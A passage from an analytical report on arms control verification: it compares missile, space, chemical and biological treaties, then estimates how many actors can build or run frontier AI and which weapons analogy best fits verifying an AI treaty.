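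Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which allowed each side to count the other's launchers from space. Satellites cannot fully explain it, because American spy satellites were already flying in 1964, although they improved a great deal afterwards. Vaynman and Volpe place more emphasis on the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles and its space programme. By 1972 it kept most of its long-range missiles in silos and launched spacecraft on larger rockets from well-known sites, so American analysts could tell the two apart.

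The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the camera and the other concerns what it photographed. But the two proposals differed in other ways. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, a disadvantage it had largely overcome by 1972. SALT I also limited launchers, which satellites could see, whereas the freeze had focused on the missiles themselves.

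Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s there were few satellites, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could spot nuclear weapons in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned them, and the superpowers relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. During the 1970s, satellites became useful for navigation, weather, communications and many other purposes, and new spacecraft could approach and dock with other objects in orbit.

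The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, each time without success. In the first talks, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help but could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

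The dates of these talks make it harder to blame the failure on poor relations. The first round stalled months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, in the same year the two governments signed SALT II. The last round failed while they were implementing the INF Treaty and negotiating START, both of which included inspections.

Still, the Reagan administration also wanted to develop missile defences in space, and a ban on anti-satellite weapons could have hindered that work. A government that does not want a ban has a reason to call it unverifiable. Coe and Vaynman also report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look unreasonable. Negotiators' statements about verification are therefore useful evidence, but they were not always sincere.

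### Why chemistry and biology came out differently

States accepted inspectors for chemical weapons, but nearly the same group has failed to agree on inspectors for biological ones. This contrast should be an ideal test of Vaynman and Volpe's theory, but they give the two technologies the same scores. Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart in both, and both have niche military uses and widespread industrial ones.

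Vaynman and Volpe explain the different results by weighing the concerns of armed forces and companies. They argue that armed forces saw few risks in chemical inspections and that companies did not object strongly. Governments already inspected chemical plants for safety, and by the 1990s the industry was mature, so it had fewer valuable secrets. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and fought harder to protect them. Vaynman and Volpe therefore treat chemical technology as if it were niche and biotechnology as if it were widespread.

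This account is plausible, but it depends on two researchers who already knew the outcome deciding which concerns had been more important. The scores alone did not predict the result. The record is also less clear-cut than their account. In 1984 the office of the US defense secretary wanted chemical inspectors to have unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that this would expose sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons. So part of the American military did see a serious risk, which managed access later reduced.

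In biology, governments as well as companies wanted to protect their secrets. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who conclude that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 mainly to protect its own biodefence work. The United States rejected Tóth's draft protocol ten years later.

The BWC also complicates Vaynman and Volpe's theory because it belongs to the group in which the theory predicts treaties will fail. They count it as a flawed exception that still broadly supports the theory, since it has no inspections and for years other states could not prove that the Soviet Union was breaking it. They suggest that no treaty might have been better. It is fair to distinguish a working treaty from a weak one, but very little could count against the theory if both a missing treaty and a badly flawed one count as support.

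How well the BWC fits the theory also depends on the dates they chose. Their period of widespread biotechnology begins in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. Yet they also say that the number of uses exploded in 1973, when techniques for genetically modifying organisms became available, a year after the BWC opened for signature. If the period began in 1973, the BWC would count as a treaty on a niche technology, for which the theory expects intrusive inspections. The treaty has no such inspections, so it would fit the theory less well.

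With 29 episodes, a few such choices can change the overall impression. Only seven episodes fall into the two groups with the most extreme predictions, and two of these are spacecraft before and after 1970. Another is motor vehicles, which governments might not have wanted to limit even if they had known how. Vaynman and Volpe say that several cases, including airships, torpedoes and hypersonic vehicles, neither support nor contradict their theory. Their predictions fit the broad pattern, but the evidence is closer to a set of well-organised case studies than to a statistical test.

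### What else could explain the pattern

The end of the Cold War is an obvious alternative explanation, since the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile sites only in 1987. By then, Soviet leaders had changed their minds about the danger. Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected at a Politburo meeting in August 1986 that foreign inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been an attempt to hide weaknesses.

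Negotiators also found ways to make inspections less revealing. An early American proposal had demanded access to any site. Critics in Washington nicknamed it "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet officers inspect a Kellogg's cereal factory. For the missile factory at Votkinsk, the United States developed an X-ray scanner that could measure a missile's second stage without opening the container. This measurement was enough to tell a banned missile from a permitted one.

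The outcomes therefore depended on both politics and technology. A friendlier relationship makes a state less afraid of what its rival will do with information from inspections, so in the model inspections raise *M* by less. But friendlier relations did not produce a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1980s or save the Trilateral Process on biological weapons in the 1990s.

Military usefulness is another possible explanation, because governments give up weapons more easily when they think they don't need them. This helps to explain why the superpowers capped their nuclear weapons but banned chemical and biological ones, but it does much less to explain why only the chemical ban has inspectors. If anything, a weapon that seems useless needs less verification. Iraq had used poison gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, so negotiators had recent evidence that a country might gain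 by cheating on a chemical weapons ban.

The attitude of industry fits the different treatment of chemistry and biology better than either of these explanations. But the technology affects that attitude, because a company's willingness to admit inspectors depends on what they could learn. Reputation and trade also gave chemical companies more reason to cooperate than biotechnology companies had.

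Coe and Vaynman are sceptical of explanations based on domestic politics. Hawks usually oppose a treaty because they think its monitoring is too weak to catch a cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that if more monitoring carried no risk, governments could agree on enough to satisfy the hawks. This assumes that hawks object mainly to weak monitoring. Some may want military superiority instead, although Coe and Vaynman answer that even these hawks should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

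Vaynman's 2026 book gives domestic politics a larger role, linking arms control to political volatility inside states. This fits the years around 1990, when the Soviet Union changed rapidly and then collapsed, and when governments concluded START I and the CWC. But the same upheaval affected talks on every kind of weapon, so it could explain why so many agreements came at once but not why they left out satellites and biological laboratories.

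Data from Uppsala University on 128 arms control treaties also suggest that timing matters. They show 17 new verified agreements in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40% of the treaties have no oversight, whereas Koremenos found that 89% of disarmament agreements provided for monitoring. The two projects probably differ in which treaties they include or what they count as oversight.

Negotiations on a protocol for the BWC began in 1995, when governments were still accepting inspections under other treaties, but six years of work did not settle what an inspector could usefully learn in a vaccine plant. Tóth finished his draft protocol in 2001, just as that run of agreements ended, and the United States rejected it. Within about a year, the United States had also left the ABM Treaty and signed a missile treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions of its own. Given that timing,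 it might have rejected a chemical treaty in 2001 too.

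## How many actors can build frontier AI, and for how long?

In December 2026 three American companies lead in frontier AI, and two more are close behind. About a dozen firms, almost all in the United States or China, can match the leaders' models within a year. Anyone who can rent a couple of servers can run the models that some of these firms publish. An AI treaty could target any of these groups, which differ enormously in size.

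### The leaders

In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score that combines many tests.

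Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, also have enough computing power to compete. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much computing power each developer used at the end of 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
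| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A company with a million of these chips could do dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship model.

All five developers belong to American companies, although Britain has some legal authority over Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London. The United States could therefore regulate every leading developer without a treaty, but Chinese firms could catch up while the American ones held back.

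A company can also be capable of building frontier AI without having trained a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon could probably each set up a frontier developer within a year or two if they wanted to, which would bring the count to seven.

### Why there are so few

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than most countries spend on their armed forces.

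Companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, and that figure would understate the cost of entering the field. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A newcomer with enough money for one very large run would still have to learn how to make it work.

Spending will keep growing. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to its prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Tom's Hardware and Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) put its commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because they count different contracts. Anthropic's revenue in the same half-year was $16.3 billion, so these plans depend on its revenue growing very fast.

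Even a well-funded actor needs advanced chips, which come through a short chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. Exporters can therefore withhold chips or the machines used to make them, as they could withhold fissile material for nuclear weapons.

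Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner, so the exact share is uncertain. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three-quarters of that to chips Google designed. This makes Google less dependent on Nvidia, but it still depends on chip factories.

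Chinese developers have the most trouble getting chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. At the low numerical precision that companies often use to run models, the Nvidia chip can perform up to 25 times as many operations per second, and it has twice the memory. A Chinese firm could make up for this by using more chips if Chinese factories could make enough.

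Until recently, Chinese firms could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on these rentals. The Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

### The followers

Firms that can match the frontier after some delay include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Amazon in the United States. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi probably can too. Several of these firms publish open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely, so the lag between open and closed models helps measure how far behind they are.

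In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the leading model by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This test favors the open model, which needs to win only 5% of resampled comparisons. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the older leader's, the lag grows to six months.

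Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best models, so outsiders cannot compare them.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.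 DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was released, so the four-to-seven-month range somewhat understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly underestimate them. Its simulated networks lacked active defenders, and it warns against applying the results to other abilities. It does not claim that open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

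Later measurements do not show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a broader index, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The methods differ, but nearly all the estimates fall between three and nine months.

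### Copying from a stronger model

These lags are shorter than you would expect from the followers' computing power. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, almost as high as the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about one-eleventh as much training compute as OpenAI. Its figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but even a large error would not fully explain how Moonshot scored almost as high with less compute.

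*Distillation* may be part of the explanation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese firms made much of their progress this way, though several leading Chinese developers deny it.

Distillation is limited because followers can copy only what a leader lets them see. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model in a similar way. These restrictions may explain why copied skills are uneven. In tests, AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at attacking software, and The Decoder suggests distillation as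 a possible reason.

If distillation explains much of the catching up, the leaders could lengthen the lag by restricting access to their best models. But they would lose customers, so they probably wouldn't restrict everything they sell.

### What happens to a billion-dollar run

Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold a year, the same result costs $1 billion ÷ 3³, or about $37 million, after three years. If it falls sixfold a year, the cost is $1 billion ÷ 6³, or about $4.6 million.

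Published estimates vary widely. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a sixfold annual fall is slightly above the range.

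| Yearly fall in compute | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $588 million | $346 million | $204 million |
| 3 times | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| 6 times | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million |

The difference matters a great deal for a treaty because hundreds of companies and nearly every government could find $50 million for something they badly wanted. The cost of the run would fall to that level in about 20 months at the sixfold rate, in under three years at the threefold rate, and in more than five and a half years at the slowest.

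Epoch's data give a rough check on these rates. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch's index in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with about one-sixth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, even before allowing for DeepSeek-V3's higher score. A single pair of models is weak evidence, though, and comparing GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5 would imply a far faster fall.

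The example covers the cost of one successful run, but not the failed runs, experiments, data and salaries that precede it. If the follower uses distillation, the example also excludes what someone else paid to train the stronger model. A company with $37 million would still have to find someone willing to rent it the chips, which export controls may prevent. On the other hand, the example doesn't account for improvements in chips, which would make the run even cheaper.

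### Running a copy

Training a model takes a huge cluster, but running a copy does not. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They take up about 1.1 terabytes when stored at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them can hold the model, and two standard eight-chip servers would be enough to run it. A university could buy these servers, and a much smaller organisation could rent them for a few days.

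In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At least thousands of organisations could therefore run a near-frontier model, and they could be in almost any country.

The best open-weight models can do serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, which made headlines in January 2025, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

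Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer with a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year of their release. By late 2026, however, one popular model of this size, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, scored only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies, and run the model where nobody monitors it. The US CAISI, AISI's counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software attacks even with its safeguards in place.

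The number of holders therefore depends on what a few publishers decide. All the November flagships have closed weights, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. But Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model, and Nvidia plans to expand its own range, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated banning open weights during the summer and decided against it.

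A thief could get the latest closed model without waiting for anyone to publish an equivalent. In 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Copying 1.1 terabytes of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about two and a half hours. Companies can slow the copying by limiting how much data leaves their servers, but a foreign intelligence service that got the weights would have little trouble finding enough chips to run them.

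### Why the lead may stay with a few

The cost of reaching a given capability falls over time, but the leading models also keep getting more capable. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. When a follower can match the result of an earlier billion-dollar training run for $37 million, the leaders may already be spending $10 billion on the next one. By this argument, the actors that matter are still those that can pay for the newest model, and their number may shrink.

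Anyone who has the weights also needs chips to run many copies at once. Two servers can run a model for a small team, but they can't run a hundred thousand copies to do weapons research or attack thousands of networks at the same time. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went on running models for users, and Anthropic says customer demand consistently exceeds its compute. If an AI system's power comes mostly from the number of copies running, the owners of large data centres will keep their advantage even after the weights leak.

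Using AI to do AI research could widen the gap further. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have its models improve their own successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer with better models and more chips might then improve its models faster than anyone could copy them.

This case is strong for military and economic competition, where a state cares about being ahead of its rival, but much weaker for capabilities that are dangerous no matter who is ahead. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model appears, and a small group would need only a few copies of it.

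The leaders also may not be able to keep increasing their compute so quickly. Epoch AI points out that their compute has grown faster than the world's total supply because most AI chips were being used for other purposes. Once the leaders use a much larger share, which could happen within a few years, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A slowdown would give the followers time to catch up.

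### Limits on training and limits on possession

For a treaty that limits training, what matters most is how many actors can afford the largest runs. Today those actors are a handful of American companies, with Chinese firms some months behind, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of them. It would also have to cover cloud companies, since a developer without its own chips can rent computing power from them.

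Such a treaty would need regular revision. Suppose it banned any run above a fixed amount of compute, and efficiency improved threefold a year. After three years, a developer who stayed just below the limit could build a model that would have needed 27 times the permitted compute when the treaty was signed. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady, and each reduction would bring more companies under it. The number of followers and the rate at which costs fall therefore determine how long a treaty with few parties could work. (Whether anyone could verify such a limit is a separate problem.)

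A treaty that limits possession has to cover everyone who can run a copy. While a model's weights are closed, that may be one company and its cloud suppliers, and a government can realistically guard the weights. Once the weights are published, there could be thousands of holders within days, and the parties to the treaty would have no practical way to make them all delete their copies. The parties would have to decide which capabilities were too dangerous to publish, and do so before an open-weight developer reached them. On the 2026 estimates, they would have between three and nine months after a capability first appeared in a closed model.

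## Which of the three technologies does frontier AI resemble?

Training a frontier model is most like making fissile material, because both require scarce equipment and a large plant. The trained model is more like a pathogen, because anyone who has one copy can make more. Frontier AI companies resemble chemical manufacturers, because both are private and sell mostly lawful products. Researchers who favour different comparisons are often looking at different parts of the technology.

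### Five properties compared

Verification is easier when production is visible from outside. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that training runs are detectable because they need physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are.

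Smaller training runs are much harder to detect. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives Amazon's 960-megawatt campus as an example of a site that outsiders can detect and monitor. At full power, that campus would draw about 6,400 times as much power as BLOOM's training did.

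A trained model is only a file. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites critics who object that AI is digital and hard to detect. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) discusses how easily people can copy weights and how firms might tie them to particular hardware. Repeating a training run, however, takes another large supply of chips.

AI also has enormous civilian value. Lamberth and Scharre compare it with electricity and the internal combustion engine. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A finished model may be just as easy to repurpose. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) notes that an army can take a model built for logistics and use it to choose targets.

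Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, says that monitoring a cluster could inadvertently reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its research. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says it is unclear whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement without seeing valuable intellectual property.

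| Property | Missiles | Fissile material | Chemicals | Pathogens | AI training runs | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signs of production | Clear for silos, weaker for mobile missiles | Large plants, though centrifuges are easier to hide | Weapons plants can look like ordinary factories | Few; a small laboratory may be enough | Large data centres with heavy power use (Ansari) | Almost none, because a model is digital (Hatz) |
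| Ease of copying the finished product | Hard; each missile needs a factory | Hard; each kilogram takes enrichment or reprocessing | Each batch needs new ingredients | Easy; a tiny sample will grow | Hard; another run needs scarce chips (Ansari) | Easy (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*) |
| Civilian value | Low, apart from related space rockets | Reactor fuel and research | Very high | High, for vaccines and medicine | High, for medical models among others (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | Very high, like electricity (Lamberth and Scharre) |
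| Speed of conversion to harmful use | Already weapons | Days to months, depending on its form | Immediate for chlorine, slower for nerve-agent ingredients | Fast, with the same equipment | Fast; one cluster can do civilian and military work (Daley) | Fast; users can re-task a model (Wan and colleagues) |
| Secrets exposed by inspection | Warhead designs and base defences | Centrifuge designs | Manufacturing methods | Valuable strains and gaps in biodefence | Research methods and national computing capacity (Daley) | Possibly the code or the model itself (Baker) |

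A single property can decide whether a treaty works, so the technology that matches frontier AI in the most rows is not necessarily the best model. For example, if a weapon could be copied for free, a ban that inspectors enforced perfectly at the factory would still fail once one copy got out.

### The nuclear case

Baker's argument covers only rules on training with thousands of specialised chips, which makes it narrower than the slogan "an IAEA for AI" implies. One such rule would require developers to stop training a model if its hacking ability reaches an agreed level. Verification would depend on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of each chip's activity.

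Baker compares the difficulty of verifying an AI agreement with that of verifying nuclear ones. Governments would have to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even told each other where their missile bases were. AI companies might fear that inspectors would expose their secrets, as the operators of centrifuge plants did. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than that of nuclear inspections. No AI inspectorate exists, but the IAEA also started small, inspecting research reactors before it took on other facilities.

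Baker's "qualified optimism" depends on two preparations. Engineers must find affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and governments must set up a limited system that they can expand when they have the political will.

AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore proposes treating these chips like enriched uranium. It also cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, so a limit on compute would at least restrict something closely related to capability.

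Baker also reports that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and successful cheating would not appear in the record.

The main problem with the nuclear comparison is that counting chips does not show what they are used for. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but a chip that has just been used for a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has been used for weather forecasting. Inspectors would therefore learn less from locating every chip than from locating all the uranium.

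Ansari says that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that also used network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Even at 95% accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be innocent. If a country ran 1,000 large computing jobs, 20 of them undeclared training runs, and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 innocent jobs.

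Recognising a training run still would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear verification, where experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Some researchers study what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

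Logs on the chips could help by recording how much computation a run used, but they are not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Firms that started in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on them.

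### The chemical case

The OPCW's system of thresholds and limited inspections at private companies seems to suit AI developers, which are also mostly private and have many legitimate customers. The fact that the industry is private therefore supports the chemical comparison, though it counts against the nuclear one.

AI law also uses thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari notes that regulators rely on the developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. The Act therefore has something like the CWC's declarations but no equivalent of its inspections.

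Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who analysed inspection provisions in 33 treaties, would model an AI inspectorate partly on the OPCW because of how it involves industry. They say the comparison fails in some respects, for example because a cluster of chips has many civilian uses while sarin has none.

Most plants on the OPCW's inspection list handle chemicals that, like frontier AI, have civilian uses. The main difference is in what inspectors can look for. At a plant making weedkiller ingredients, a trace of nerve agent would be strong evidence of a violation, whatever the owner said. A data centre has no equivalent substance to test for, so inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous, and honest experts might disagree.

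Rules for AI would also go out of date faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the CWC's original procedures still largely work, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. It might be hard to hire people who can keep up. The researchers estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000–3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI.

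Copying is a bigger problem than any of these. A factory that turns its phosphorus trichloride into sarin has less phosphorus trichloride left, so inspectors can compare what it bought with what it sold. Destroying a tonne of nerve agent left Russia with a tonne less, but inspectors who watch a company delete a model can't tell whether other copies remain. The quantity of a chemical is often the best clue to its purpose, but counting copies of a model would help inspectors little, because anyone with one copy can make a thousand.

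Hardware might make models more like physical goods. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes encrypting weights so that only approved hardware can run them. It also describes a company, Taalas, that builds a model's weights permanently into its chips. Inspectors could count those chips as they count drums of chemicals. But the developer must have an ordinary copy of the weights before it can encrypt them or build them into chips, so these methods would help much more against thieves than against a government that wanted to keep a secret copy.

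*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that the security of AI projects fell far short of what would stop a capable state. Even protection from thieves was poor at the time.

### The biological case

Vaynman and Volpe expect conventional arms control to fail for AI in much the same way as it has for biotechnology. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from the outside, and any clue to its purpose will be deep in its code. An inspector who could read that code might also learn about other weapons and commercial products that use it, so no government would want to give inspectors the access they need.

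Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour rather than capability. Governments would agree on what nobody may do with AI and watch for the effects, without trying to find out who had built what. The Geneva Protocol took this approach to poison gas. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the drawback that states can respond only after the damage is done.

It can also be hard to tell from the damage what part AI played. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was outdated data in an AI targeting system.

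Wan and colleagues also see a parallel between autonomous weapons and biological agents, because developers can use civilian hardware for both. The parallel is weaker for frontier training, because a few people in a small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen but cannot train a frontier model. Vaynman and Volpe's verdict covers all AI, most of which is cheap and widespread. By their criteria, an expensive training run at one of a few large sites should count as less integrated than AI in general. Daley, who draws on their work, says frontier compute "sits uneasily between" fixed missiles and biology.

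A treaty on frontier training also would not have to separate military from civilian work if it applied the same limit to every run above a certain size, because inspectors would only need to establish the size of the run. But the limit would also hold back civilian research, so governments might refuse it even if inspectors could verify compliance.

Inspections could still expose secrets, and Daley thinks this risk could grow as monitoring improves. A government that fears espionage will share less data, which makes other governments doubt its compliance more. Opponents of the treaty then use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. AI tools could help inspectors learn more from limited data, but they could also help spies. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

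As a remedy, Daley proposes letting the inspected side check exactly what the monitoring system collects, keeps and passes on, but admits it is still conjecture whether that can work against a hostile state. Vaynman and Volpe may therefore be too pessimistic about detecting large training runs but right about what inspections would expose.

### Does it help to treat each stage separately?

A treaty could treat training as a nuclear or chemical arms control problem, by tracking chips and inspecting large training runs. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments would face a problem closer to biological arms control, where they cannot find every sample and have to prepare for misuse.

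This is more accurate than picking one analogy for all of AI, but it could suggest that success at the first stage will last. Hatz reports that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports controls on chips, acknowledges that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls. Timing is therefore crucial. Daley points out that if a system detects a banned run only after someone has copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

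Dividing AI into training and released weights also leaves out models that a company has trained but not released, including the most capable ones. Until somebody steals or releases these weights, they are closer to a guarded industrial secret than to a spreading germ, and an agreement might do more good by requiring better security than by adding inspections.

A model's capability also depends on more than its original training run. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computation when it answers a question. Ansari warns that developers might avoid a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling a stronger one or spreading a run across several places that report separately. A treaty that covered only the largest training runs could miss all of these.

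Released weights are easier to control than the comparison with pathogens can suggest, because they do nothing until somebody runs them, whereas a contagious pathogen spreads on its own. Running them on a large scale also takes a data centre, which governments can look for, though they would have no easy way to stop a small group from running a few copies.

### Critics of the analogies
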